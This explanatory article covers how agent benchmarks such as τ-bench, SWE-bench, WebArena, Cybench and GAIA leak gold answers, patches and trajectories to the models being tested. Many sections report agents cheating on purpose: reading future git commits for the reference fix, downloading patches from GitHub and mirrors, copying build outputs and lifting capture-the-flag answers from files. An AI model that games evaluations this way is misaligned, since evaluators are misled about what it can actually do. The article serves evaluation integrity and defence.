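# Benchmark leakage through packaged gold trajectories

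## What is a gold trajectory, and why do benchmarks include them?

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks and a program that scores attempts at them. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare AI systems that take actions, such as changing a flight booking or repairing software. Many of them come with worked solutions. A gold trajectory is a recorded sequence of steps that solves one of the tasks. The benchmark's makers keep it as a reference or a demonstration. But if the model being tested can read the solution while it works, its score no longer measures whether it can do the task.

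### The parts of an agent benchmark

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control code that pass its output to a browser, a command line or a company's database and return the results. A harness is the software that starts the tasks, runs the agent and computes the score. The grader is the part of the harness that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For tasks that involve files and programs, the agent usually works in a container, which is an isolated computing environment. The harness creates a new container from a container image, which packages the file system and software for that task.

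One set-up in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, with Harbor as the harness and Docker for the containers. The scaffold was the coding tool Claude Code, running the model qwen3.7-plus. The score reflects the whole set-up, and changing any part can change it.

HAL, a public leaderboard, compares nine models on nine benchmarks using a common harness (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*). On its airline customer-service tasks, a general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points below a purpose-built one. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap to the grader, which runs only when a conversation formally ends. The general-purpose scaffold often ended conversations another way, so the harness recorded about half of its attempts as failures without grading them. When Liu graded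 those attempts, the pooled gap disappeared.

### One airline task from start to finish

Those airline tasks come from *τ-bench*, and one of them is a useful example because it contains every kind of solution that matters later. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark at the company Sierra to test agents that serve customers under a written company policy. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The airline's database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has 13 tools, six of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction hidden from the agent.

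In the first airline task, the customer is Mia Li, who wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on 20 May, in economy and no earlier than 11 a.m. She prefers a direct flight but accepts one stop, and if there are several options she takes the cheapest. She has three bags, wants no insurance and hopes to pay with her two travel certificates. If the airline accepts only one, she wants to use the larger and put the rest on a particular credit card. The agent starts with only the policy and the tools, so it must ask her for these details.

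Yao and colleagues print a run in which the model gpt-4o succeeds. It looks up Li's profile, searches for direct flights and finds two that both leave too early. It then searches for one-stop flights and finds four, two of which leave late enough and cost $255 and $261. Li picks the cheaper one. The policy allows one certificate per reservation, so Li pays $250 with the larger certificate and $5 with the card. Her three bags are free because she is a gold member flying economy. After Li confirms, the agent books the flight.

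τ-bench annotates this task with a single reference action, a call to the booking tool with every argument filled in, including the two flight numbers and the zero bags that Li must pay for. The agent made four tool calls, but three only read the database and didn't change it. τ-bench thus stores its gold trajectories in a shortened form, mostly the steps that change something. Some tasks have no reference actions at all. *ReIn* (2026), which reused the benchmark for a different experiment, dropped those tasks, along with tasks whose reference actions only read data and tasks that required particular values in the agent's reply, which left 27 of the 50 airline tasks.

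When the conversation ends, the grader computes a reward r = r_action × r_output. The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the target database and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the annotation requires, such as the amount a customer would save by returning an item. Li's task requires no such information, so its reward depends only on the database. As Liu describes, the grader obtains the target database by resetting the data and replaying the gold actions on it. The gold actions therefore have to be present wherever the grader runs, and a maintainer cannot delete them from the package without breaking the scoring.

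### What each kind of solution gives away

A gold answer is the final answer or end state that the grader treats as correct, without the steps that lead to it. In Li's case, it is the target database with her new reservation in it. A model that learns a gold answer has little more than the outcome of one task. That is enough for a question with a short factual answer, because the model can repeat the string. It may not be enough for an agent task, because a model can know that a program must compile and print a certain output without being able to write that program.

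The gold trajectory supplies the missing steps. A model that had Li's reference action in its prompt could copy the booking call without searching, comparing fares or consulting the policy on certificates. It could also book without asking her to confirm. That would break the airline's policy, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not detect a missing confirmation.

A trajectory can also help with tasks other than its own, depending on its form. The bare booking call contains flight numbers that are useless for the next customer, but the full transcript shows an agent checking direct flights before connections, applying the one-certificate rule and working out a gold member's baggage allowance, steps that other airline tasks may also require.

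*τ²-Bench* (2025), the paper on the successor to τ-bench, tests how much knowing the steps helps an agent. In a condition called Oracle Plan, the agent is given the sequence of tool calls that solves each task, including those the customer has to make. Agents in the telecom domain did better with the plan than under the default set-up. The paper uses the difference to estimate how much of the difficulty lies in working out what to do rather than in guiding a customer through it.

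An oracle solution is a script or patch that ships with a task to prove that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts a correct solution. It is even easier to exploit because a model with a command line may be able to run the script and pass without understanding it. A model can also learn the method by reading it.

"Gold" means only that the grader accepts the solution. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer asked for the total cost of her remaining flights. They cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly reported $708, but the grader failed it because the annotation required the text "1628". HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known grading or specification problems, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) distinguishes keys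 that contradict the written policy from keys that contradict what the database returns. An agent that has seen a wrong key can pass a task that an honest agent would fail, so leakage can raise a score above what flawless work would earn.

### Why designers ship solutions

The simplest reason to include a gold trajectory is to show that a task can be done. If every model fails a task, the scores don't show whether it is impossible or just hard. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each Terminal-Bench task comes with an oracle solution that demonstrates a valid approach, along with an instruction, a container environment, and tests that check the result. Human recordings can serve the same purpose. For *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark of small operations in graphical interfaces, three annotators each completed all 278 tasks in a validation subset,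 and none of them flagged a task as broken or ambiguous while recording.

Solutions are also useful for testing the grader. If a known correct solution fails, something is wrong with the tests. Checking whether the grader accepts bad work requires recordings that should fail. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which evaluates automated judges of computer-use agents, uses the same recordings for both checks. Its annotators wrote pairs of slightly different tasks, so that completing one counts as failing the other, and recorded themselves doing each. Each recording therefore satisfies one instruction and violates the other, and a judge that approves it under both has made a mistake. The collection contains 850 trajectories and 166 hours of video.

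Some designers include gold trajectories so they can score an agent's steps as well as its final result. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* describes the τ²-bench evaluator as able to check an agent's tool calls against a list of expected calls, in addition to comparing databases. *ComponentBench* uses its human traces to measure how efficiently agents act. On the tasks they solved, agents took between 1.27 and 3.02 times as many actions as the annotators did.

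Developers can also put worked examples in the prompt, so the model sees several solved cases before it gets a new one. This is called few-shot prompting, and Kapoor and colleagues list a scaffold that uses it for τ-bench's airline tasks. The technique is common, and it is sound as long as the examples come from outside the set of tasks being scored.

Trajectories are also useful as training data, though this case involves an archive of test runs rather than a training set packaged by a benchmark's makers. Kapoor and colleagues released all their agent logs for further research, and Liu warns anyone who might fine-tune a model on them (train it further on selected examples). τ-bench's grader replays the gold actions through the same software that records the agent's actions, and HAL saved the combined list as the agent's own. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records.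 In 58 of those records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete gold sequence.

### When a packaged solution becomes leakage

Training a new model on those records would cause training contamination, the exposure of a model to test tasks or their solutions during training. Test-time leakage is exposure during the evaluation run.

Contamination and leakage at test time call for different remedies. Testing a model released before the benchmark was published rules out contamination but does not prevent leakage at test time. Yao and colleagues published τ-bench in June 2024, with customers, flights and tasks they had made up for it. The models they tested included gpt-4-32k-0613, which OpenAI had frozen in June 2023. That model could not have seen the tasks in training, because they did not yet exist. But if someone had pasted Li's reference action into its prompt,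 it could have copied the booking as easily as any newer model.

Test-time leakage can occur only if a solution exists, the model can reach it during the run, and it is relevant to a scored task.

A solution is within a model's reach if the model can access it by any path, such as the prompt, the file system, a tool or the network. A run is compromised even if the model ignores a solution in its working folder, because nobody can tell from the score alone whether the model used it.

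Whether a trajectory bears on a scored task is the hardest part to judge. A solution to that same task clearly does, but a transcript from an unscored task that teaches the general method does not, since otherwise all few-shot prompting would be illegitimate. Near-copies, such as the same problem with a new customer name, fall in between and are best judged by how much of what the grader checks the model could copy from them.

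A solution in a public repository does not meet the condition if the agent cannot reach it. τ-bench's tasks and reference actions have been on the code-hosting site GitHub since the benchmark's release, but in the standard set-up the agent can only talk to the customer and call the airline's tools, none of which opens a file or a web page. A private split, the tasks that maintainers withhold, relies on the same barrier. HAL's general-purpose agent has to open a file to read the airline policy, so it could also open a solution stored in the same folder. Agents with web access may find solutions online. Kapoor and colleagues caught agents on other benchmarks finding the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, and looking up the gold answer there.

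A model can also receive leaked test examples without searching for them. HAL's page *TAU-bench Airline* reports that all results from the few-shot scaffold, whose demonstration file contained examples from the test set, were removed in December 2025.

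## How did test examples get into τ-bench's official few-shot agent?

The HAL team at Princeton University used the few-shot agent from τ-bench's repository for the airline tasks. The agent read its worked examples from the file MockAirlineDomainEnv-few_shot.jsonl. Kapoor and colleagues report that the file held test examples, "not just training demonstrations", which leaves open whether some of the examples were legitimate.

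They don't explain how the test examples got there, and τ-bench's maintainers don't appear to have either. It would have been an easy mistake to make. The airline domain has only 50 tasks and HAL scores all of them, so any demonstration taken from those tasks would be a test example. The repository also contains a folder of past runs on both domains, provided, according to the README, because the benchmark can be expensive to run. A developer who built the demonstration file from records like these would have filled it with test tasks, but there is no evidence that this happened.

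### What the model saw

Few-shot prompting relies on a model's tendency to handle a new case like the solved ones in its prompt. For an airline agent, the examples might show how to write a tool call, or that the agent should look up a customer's membership before quoting a baggage fee.

Suppose the file included the task of Mia Li, the customer flying to Seattle. The scaffold could then put her solution in the prompt before she sent her first message, and the examples would encourage the model to copy the booking call in it.

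The model can't avoid reading the leaked examples, because they are part of its input. It hasn't searched for an answer, opened a forbidden file or ignored an instruction. Kapoor and colleagues nonetheless list this behaviour under "Cheating / Gaming" in their criteria for reviewing transcripts, and their example for τ-bench is an agent that passes by using leaked data in a few-shot prompt. The label fits an agent that looks up the answers online, but here the fault was in the scaffold, so cutting off the agent's internet access or telling it not to cheat would have made no difference.

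### How HAL found the leak

HAL's harness records every language model call, including the prompt, so the leaked examples were in the logs from the first run. The team found them only after finishing the evaluations.

Kapoor and colleagues credit the discovery of the leak to Docent, a tool in which a language model searches transcripts for behaviour described in a written rubric. They uploaded the logs and began with simple questions about six kinds of behaviour, including gaming, then refined these into more detailed rubrics, with GPT-5 as the judge. The gaming rubric for τ-bench covered only clear cases, such as access to leaked gold answers or hidden tests. They don't show the transcript that revealed the leak, so Docent may have detected the overlap itself, or it may have flagged an odd run that a person then traced to the file.

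The runs had cost about $1,000, which was small compared with the roughly $40,000 that HAL spent on evaluations overall. When the team removed τ-bench, the log analysis shrank from 2,184 transcripts to 1,634, and from 48 combinations of model and scaffold to 36. The leak therefore affected 550 transcripts from 12 combinations, at a little under $2 per transcript. Twelve complete runs of 50 tasks would have produced 600 transcripts, and the paper doesn't explain why there were 50 fewer.

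### How often would a task come with its own solution?

Finding test examples in the file doesn't show how many scored tasks they affected. Kapoor and colleagues don't report how many records the file holds, how many test tasks those records cover, how the agent chooses among them, or whether each record is a full transcript or only a list of actions. We can still work out how much each of these details would matter.

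Suppose the file holds N records, each for a different task, and the agent draws k of them at random for every new conversation. There are C(N, k) possible draws, of which C(N − 1, k − 1) include any particular record. If a scored task has a record in the file, the chance that the agent sees that task's own solution is

P = C(N − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k) = k/N.

If a file of 20 records includes one for the task being tested, an agent that draws 5 of them has a 1 in 4 chance of seeing the solution. If the file has only 5 records, the agent sees the solution every time. A second record for the same task in the file of 20 raises the chance to about 45%.

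The same reasoning gives an upper limit on how much an agent could gain by copying. If m of the records solve scored tasks, the agent sees a task's own solution on an average of m × k/N tasks in a full run. Since m cannot exceed N, this average cannot exceed k. Each of the 50 airline tasks is worth 2 percentage points, so an agent that sees five random examples can gain at most 10 points on average this way. The real gain would be smaller, because the model would have passed some of those tasks anyway.

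The limit depends on the random draw. An agent that always uses the first k records exposes the solutions to the same k tasks in every run. Some few-shot agents instead search for the example most similar to the current request. That would be much worse here, because the closest match to Li's request is probably the record of Li's own task. Nearly every task in the file would then come with its solution, and that would be almost the whole test if the file covered all 50 tasks.

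### What HAL removed and what it kept

Kapoor and colleagues excluded the few-shot agent's results from their analysis, and so lost part of a comparison between specialised scaffolds and HAL's general-purpose one. They had run the comparison on three benchmarks but give counts for only two, CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing scientific papers) and SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software). The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 runs on the first and 11 of 12 on the second. They still list the few-shot agent among their scaffolds in the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, with a note about the leak.

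The changelog on *TAU-bench Airline* dates the scores' removal from the public leaderboard to 8 December 2025, about two months after the paper came out, so they may have stayed online for some weeks after the team knew they were invalid. According to the changelog, all remaining results use a "Tool Calling" agent. That isn't quite right, because two of the top three airline results on Princeton University's *HAL* site come from the general-purpose agent.

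The team also kept some of the excluded runs as examples of unsafe behaviour. The paper's examples of such behaviour on airline tasks all come from the few-shot agent. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. In another, GPT-5 failed to charge for an extra bag. The abstract mentions agents misusing credit cards in flight bookings, and the supporting examples come from the same runs.

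A leaked solution makes an agent's success hard to interpret, but citing its failures is still defensible. An agent that charges the wrong card has made a real mistake whether or not it saw the answer. The examples can't show how often such mistakes happen, because the leak probably prevented some of them and may have caused others, if a model copied a detail from another customer's case.

### Were the scores meaningless?

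Kapoor and colleagues say the leak made any accuracy measurements "meaningless". They were right not to publish the scores, but they haven't shown that the scores contained no information. Their account doesn't compare the agent's results with those from a demonstration file without test examples, so the size of the inflation is unknown.

Even modest inflation would have made the scores unreliable for ranking models. On the current airline leaderboard, the top eight results lie between 48% and 56%. Direct copying from five random examples could add at most 10 points on average, enough to move a model from eighth place to first. The gain would probably also differ between models, because a weak model has more failures that a leaked answer could turn into passes.

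However, the agents still got some bookings and refunds wrong, even with test solutions in the demonstration file. When Kapoor and colleagues checked Docent's work by hand, they confirmed 94% of 36 flags for a final tool call with a wrong argument, or about 34 transcripts. They don't report whether the file covered the tasks in those transcripts.

The most direct way to measure the inflation would be to run the same models on the same tasks with new demonstrations unrelated to the test set. Removing the demonstrations would be a worse comparison because it would also remove the legitimate benefit of seeing examples. The Tool Calling agent gets no demonstrations, so the gap between its scores and the old few-shot scores would not measure leakage. Repeating all 12 combinations with a clean demonstration file would have cost roughly another $1,000.

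The team may be able to estimate the effect without new runs. The logs contain the prompts, so the team could check which demonstrations appeared in each conversation. If the agent drew them at random, the solution to a given task would have appeared in some models' prompts but not others', and the team could compare the two groups' success on that task. With k/N at 1 in 4, each covered solution would have appeared in the prompts for about 3 of the 12 combinations. That is few for any one task, but the team could pool the results across tasks. If the agent used the same demonstrations every time, this comparison wouldn't work, but the team could still rescore the runs using only tasks that were missing from the file.

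### Could HAL have caught it earlier?

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that evaluators who look only at final accuracy would never have caught the leak. They are probably right, because a score 5 or 10 points too high doesn't look strange on a benchmark where current results range from 10% to 56%. Chance alone can produce differences of that size, since a single run of 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points when the true success rate is near 50%. HAL's evaluators ran most evaluations only once because of high costs, so they had little chance of noticing the leak from the scores.

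Their broader claim, that the flaw would have gone unnoticed without automated log analysis, is harder to accept, because a short program could have compared the demonstration file with the test set before the first run. τ-bench's customers and reservations are invented, so a demonstration and a test task are very unlikely to share both a customer ID and booking details by coincidence. A matching customer ID alone would not show that a test task had been copied, since a developer could write a new request for an existing customer, but a person could check the few matches by hand.

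Kapoor and colleagues come close to saying this. One of their lessons from the incident is that anyone who uses examples in a prompt must make sure they are completely separate from the test data. Comparing the files checks this without requiring a language model to read hundreds of transcripts.

Log analysis can find problems that nobody thought to look for. The team would have compared the two files only if it suspected the demonstrations, and it had little reason to suspect code from the benchmark's official repository. It also had eight other benchmarks to set up. The comparison is still worth making in every few-shot evaluation, because the team had already spent the $1,000 by the time the logs existed.

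### Did the leak affect anyone else?

HAL's are the only known published results from the few-shot agent. The README in one fork of the τ-bench repository (a copy maintained by another user) lists airline scores for three other methods, ranging from 32.5% to 42.0% with gpt-4o, but none for the few-shot agent. Its instructions show how to run the tool-calling agent instead. The *tau bench* page for EvalScope, another harness that can run the benchmark, lists zero examples as the default.

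Kapoor and colleagues also collected earlier airline results for the models they tested. None of the seven entries lists the few-shot agent, but they don't rule out its use in every case. The DeepSeek R1 entry gives no scaffold, and three others mention only a changed user simulator. Only the o4-mini entry records that the developer used no custom tools or prompting. Some companies may also have used the agent privately, for example to choose between models, and those results would not appear in such a list.

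In March 2026 the maintainers released version 1.0.0 of the framework behind *τ²-Bench* under the name τ³-bench. They now mark the original repository as outdated but keep it available. The README for *tau2 bench* describes more than 75 task fixes, including removing incorrect expected actions and clarifying ambiguous instructions. Its summary of the fixes doesn't mention the demonstration file, and neither does the copied README of the original benchmark. Someone who downloads the old version could therefore run the few-shot agent without any warning.

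One change in the successor, *tau2 bench*, does address the likely cause. An earlier README describes separate training and test tasks for every domain, so developers can take demonstrations from outside the test set. But for anyone who is only evaluating an agent, the same README recommends the "base" split, which contains every task, to keep results comparable with earlier ones. A developer who took demonstrations from the training tasks and then evaluated on the "base" split would recreate the leak.

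## By what other routes do packaged solutions reach a model?

The few-shot agent in τ-bench's repository put test solutions in the prompt. On other benchmarks, models have found solutions in task files, a software project's history, error messages and public websites. A few developers have also included solutions in the agents they submitted. Most of these cases exposed a patch, a set of tests or a bare answer rather than a complete gold trajectory.

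### Task files

The grader needs the right answer, and it is convenient to store that answer next to the task, where an agent can easily come across it. This happened with Cybench, a set of hacking challenges taken from past capture-the-flag competitions, in which people break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a secret string called the flag. CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation centre at the standards agency NIST, found that agents in its tests had discovered a flag in a task's configuration file. Someone had included it by accident, and nothing prevented an agent from opening the file.

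The file revealed only a gold answer, but that is enough to pass a capture-the-flag task. CAISI doesn't say which models found the flag or how many runs the leak affected.

WebArena has the same weakness on a larger scale. The benchmark tests whether agents can carry out tasks on websites such as a shop or a forum. One plain-text file contains the instructions and reference answers for all 812 tasks, and the evaluator reads it when scoring an attempt. For example, one task asks for a shop's best-selling product of 2022, and the same entry in the file gives the product's name, so an agent that copied it would pass without visiting the shop.

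Whether a model can read that file depends on its tools. A model with a command line on the same machine could open it, while one that can only click and type in a browser would need a way to display a local file. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an exploit for WebArena from the leaked answers. They limited their exploits to information a model can observe and actions it can take during a normal evaluation, so they consider the answers accessible to a model. Their exploit shows that the answers are exposed, but it isn't evidence that any published WebArena score came from reading them.

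Some solutions stay in the environment although nobody packaged them as solutions. Many coding tasks ask for code that the finished project already contains. Building or installing a project creates extra copies of its files, which remain when the code is removed from the main folder. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful attempts), describes two examples. In a training environment called CodeWorld, the model copied an implementation from a build output folder into the folder where it was supposed to write its own. On the benchmark FeatureBench, it recovered the missing code from a parallel source folder, then fixed the import errors caused by the move.

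The FeatureBench run still required some programming. A score from it would partly reflect how well the model fits existing code into a project, which is a different skill from writing the feature.

### Repository history

In SWE-bench, an agent gets a bug report from a real open-source project and has to fix the bug. The project's developers have already fixed it, and the benchmark uses their change as the reference patch. The container image holds the project as it stood just before their fix.

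Programmers track changes to such projects with Git, which saves each change as a commit in a hidden folder beside the code. Moving the project back to an earlier commit changes the visible files but leaves the later commits in that folder. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) explain in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the commit history runs up to the day the benchmark's makers copied the repository, unless they clean it. An agent with a command line can search the later commits for the bug it has been assigned and read the developers' fix.

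Adams and colleagues at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, found the leak after a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped over a weekend. They print part of a transcript in which the agent has to change how the automation tool Ansible converts configuration values. The agent says it will look in the commit history for "a reference implementation", finds a later commit about the same conversion, and reads the full change.

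A commit of this kind leaks a patch, often with the tests the developers wrote for it. It isn't a gold trajectory, because it contains none of the reading and debugging that led to the patch. The missing steps make little difference to the score, since SWE-bench's grader only runs tests on the finished code.

SWE-bench leaked solutions because the maintainers' code for hiding later commits missed some of them. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) confirms that the official images still contained the fixes. The MiMo team also trained a different model, Qwen3-32B, in uncleaned images and counted keywords in its transcripts to see how often it searched for the fixes. A keyword count includes attempts whether or not they succeeded.

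The problem recurred in SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI designed as a harder successor. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark by Scale AI and Reflection AI, acknowledges the leak in both benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that the original set-up moved each project back to its starting commit without removing the history. Someone reported the problem in 2025, but Adams and colleagues still found it in their task images the following year.

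The same leak was also found in related benchmarks, including Multi-SWE-bench. SWE-PolyBench's published images had been fixed, but the code that builds them had not, so anyone who built the images from that code would bring the leak back. SWE-bench Multilingual removed other branches of the history but kept tags, which are labels that can point to later versions.

Even a thorough repair doesn't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the future commits from their images and cleaned them further in early 2026. The coding-tool company Cursor, which ran Jain's evaluations, got its images before the repair. Its model, Composer 2.5, found a fix in the history of one of them and applied it.

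Training environments have the same problem, and there the model can earn rewards for exploiting it. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, audited the environments they used to train a model at the company General Reasoning. Two of them, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, included the full project history with the later fix. SWE-smith instead leaked the solution through the project's earlier code. Its makers create a task by adding a bug to working code, and they had left the bug as an unsaved change, so an agent could see what they had altered and restore the correct version.

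Zarov and colleagues also found the finished implementation on the main branch in 519 of 2,698 tasks (about a fifth) from a MiMo coding environment. The MiMo team had reported cleaning its own training images and repeatedly checking that its model didn't exploit them. The two accounts may concern different tasks. If they concern the same ones, the checks on the model's behaviour missed a leak that other models could still exploit.

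CAISI searched its SWE-bench Verified transcripts and found some in which Claude Opus 4 viewed commits from the project's future, but none in which it saw the reference fix for its assigned bug. In one transcript, it found a later change to tests related to the bug. Such a change reveals less than a patch, but it can show the model what behaviour the grader will check.

Other models have copied the fix itself. Wang and colleagues report that the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 took patches from the commit history for roughly a quarter of the correct answers in its claimed 81.4% score on SWE-bench.

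### Feedback, metadata and instructions

A model has to go looking for a later commit. It doesn't have to look for an answer that appears in an error message.

Zarov and colleagues trained their model on 147 environments, each a set of tasks with tools and automatic scoring. Sixty of them returned some form of the reference to the model, which was the most widespread problem in their audit. In 14 environments, the model could recover solutions from files, history or the network.

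The leaks came from ordinary programming decisions. Some environments included the reference in their feedback after an attempt. Others returned a tool's result with its metadata, and the software added all of it to the model's context as text, including fields that only other programs needed. Error messages also caused leaks, because environments showed them to agents to help them retry, and a message about a failed comparison can easily contain both the expected and actual values.

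Zarov and colleagues include gold answers, scoring rubrics and the names of hidden tests in "some form of the reference", and they don't say how many environments leaked each. SWE-rebench V2, one of the public environments, responded to every failed submission with a list of the hidden tests by name and whether each had passed. A test's name can hint at the behaviour it checks, but it doesn't provide a patch. So the figure of 60 is not a count of complete answer keys. It also comes from training environments, so it doesn't show that 41% of published benchmarks have the same flaw.

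An answer leaked through feedback arrives after an attempt, so it can't change the result of a task that ends with the first submission. When the agent can submit again, it can use the feedback from a failed attempt to pass the next one.

Canedo (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, describes in detail an experiment that leaked answers in two ways. The experiment, at Siemens, tested what kind of error message helps an agent recover when a program rejects its request. The program converted recipes under rules that a model was unlikely to know, such as which certified flour brand was safe for people with coeliac disease. Agents received either a generic error, a plain-English diagnosis, or the same diagnosis with a structured suggestion that contained the exact correction. Three models each attempted ten tasks three times under each of these conditions.

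In an early version, agents given the plain-English diagnosis did about as well as those given the structured suggestion, because the diagnosis also contained the correction, including brand names, replacement ingredients and calculated amounts. Canedo rewrote the diagnoses to state only the problem, for example that the recipe required a specific certified brand.

The expected gap still didn't appear, which led to the discovery of another leak in the task prompt. Each task had a note describing what success looked like, and the program that ran the experiment copied the note into the prompt word for word. One note, written as a reminder for the experimenter, specified that the agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream. This gave away the answer in all three conditions, including the one with generic errors.

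After both repairs, structured suggestions beat plain-English diagnoses by 36.7 and 40 percentage points on the two Anthropic models, but there was no statistically significant difference on gpt-4o-mini. The leaks had worked against the method the experiment was meant to support by giving its competitors the same information. A leak that raises every score can therefore hide a real difference between methods, as well as create a false one. Canedo doesn't publish scores from before the repairs, so we can't tell how much each leak affected them.

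The structured suggestion contained the answer by design, since the experiment tested whether agents could use it. The same text in the other conditions was a leak because those agents were supposed to work without it. Even after the repairs, the conditions weren't perfectly separated. In a meringue task, naming the problem was enough to show the model what to do, and the structured suggestion added nothing.

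Task instructions can also give away the solution. Hidden tests often require a particular name or value that an agent can't guess, so the instruction has to mention it. Someone who writes the instruction from the reference patch can easily include too much. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 22 of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks because the instructions gave away test or solution details. Some instructions described the reference patch file by file. One identified the error-handling block to update inside a named function, and the repaired version describes only how the software should behave when decryption fails.

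Their rule was that an instruction must state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but must not explain how the patch implements it. Applying the rule took judgement. Automated reviewers had flagged many instructions for leakage, and the engineers who checked these flags rejected 26. They rejected leakage flags more often than any other kind. A long, precise instruction may be the only fair way to specify a task.

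### Public hosting

A solution left out of the container may still be available online, and HAL's agents found some there. Wang and colleagues treat an agent's access to the reference solution as the same flaw whether it comes through a public download or a local file.

GAIA consists of questions for general-purpose assistants, and the answers to its 165 validation questions are on Hugging Face. Developers need these answers to check their own systems. Some reference files for OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop computer tasks, are also on Hugging Face. A reference file shows the finished state of a document or spreadsheet, so the grader can compare the agent's work with it. The file is therefore a gold answer, and an agent that downloads it may be able to submit it as its own work.

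A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built exploits for both benchmarks that scored about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving any tasks (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). These scores overstate what public hosting alone can do. According to Machine Herald (2026), a news site with articles written by a language model, the GAIA exploit also exploited a matching rule that treated some different answers as equal. The OSWorld exploit altered the virtual machine directly and abused grader code that executes untrusted input. Neither article separates the points gained by downloading answers from the rest.

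Models can also find solutions in the write-ups that participants and organisers often post after capture-the-flag competitions. A write-up explains how to solve a challenge step by step, much like a gold trajectory, and many Cybench tasks have one. CAISI searched transcripts and found three cases in which GPT-5 passed with the help of an online solution, one in which o3 did, and none for the other models it checked. In the transcript that CAISI published, however, GPT-5 ignored the explanation and searched the page for text in the flag's format.

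When a benchmark is built from old software bugs, the project's public repository and every later release contain the fix. Blocking internet access to keep agents from finding it has side effects, because agents often need access to install packages. CAISI allowed access for that reason when it ran SWE-bench Verified, and it found o3 reading a newer version of the code on 2 of 498 tasks. The services that supply packages also supply the corrected version of the project under test. Zarov and colleagues found that one such service for the programming language Go would deliver any later commit.

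Later studies found much higher rates, though the rates vary widely. Jain had a language model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. According to that review, the agent found the fix or the corrected file on the public web in 57% of runs, and searched the bundled history for the fix and extracted it in 9%. Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on the 642 revised tasks with network access. The agent contacted code-hosting sites in 32 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25, or about 4%.

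The two studies used different models and tasks and counted different behaviour, so they don't show that the newer model is more honest. Jain also notes that attempts became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. How often models look up solutions therefore depends partly on the evaluator's instructions, so a low rate in one set-up is weak evidence that a benchmark is safe in another.

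Removing one copy of a solution may only send the agent to another, and a benchmark's maintainers can't be expected to know about every page that hosts one. After Zarov and colleagues cleaned the history in OpenSWE, agents fetched the repository or the developers' change from GitHub in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit. When Adams and colleagues blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives, another code-hosting site and package services, although some of these attempts failed. One agent in Jain's study found a mirror of SWE-bench that displayed the gold patch and the hidden tests.

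Some lookups are hard to classify. Adams and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task in which an agent has to reproduce a program that renders an image by tracing the paths of light. Their agent found a well-known small program of that kind on its author's website and took ideas from it. The program wasn't a copy of the solution, and programmers ordinarily look for solved problems that resemble their own. Adams and colleagues decline to call the lookup cheating outright.

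### From public pages to training data

The same public pages can also cause training contamination. AI companies train models on large collections of public text and code. These collections can include the solutions unless the companies filter out a benchmark's files or the projects it draws on.

OpenAI looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had screened for quality. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated test of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, description, reference patch and tests. It then had 15 turns to draw out details of the task from the model being tested, and it could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new task-specific information appeared.

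Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the task text for some tasks. Given part of one task's description, GPT-5.2 named the right function and wrote the new condition the developers had added. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a file, a function and the wording of a comment next to the changed lines. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the task text and the patch when prompted with only the task's identifier.

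GPT-5 knew the solution, so it could have given it away in its questions. OpenAI had another judge check the cases of strong contamination for such leaks and manually reviewed the examples it published. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model showed strong contamination on, so the finding establishes that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how much of the benchmark they remembered.

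It also doesn't establish that the models learned the patches from SWE-bench. Each reference patch is a change the project's developers had already published, so it would be in public repositories even if the benchmark had never existed. In an example from OpenAI, GPT-5.2 recalled from a project's release notes when its developers had added a certain option. The hidden tests required that option, but the task description didn't mention it. Knowing the project was enough to give the model an advantage. Gemini's answer is better evidence of exposure to the benchmark itself, because Gemini was responding to the benchmark's own label. That evidence isn't conclusive either, because the label includes the project's name and a number from its public records.

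Withholding the packaged solution therefore can't prevent contamination on its own when a benchmark is built from public code. It can be much more effective for invented tasks, such as τ-bench's airline bookings.

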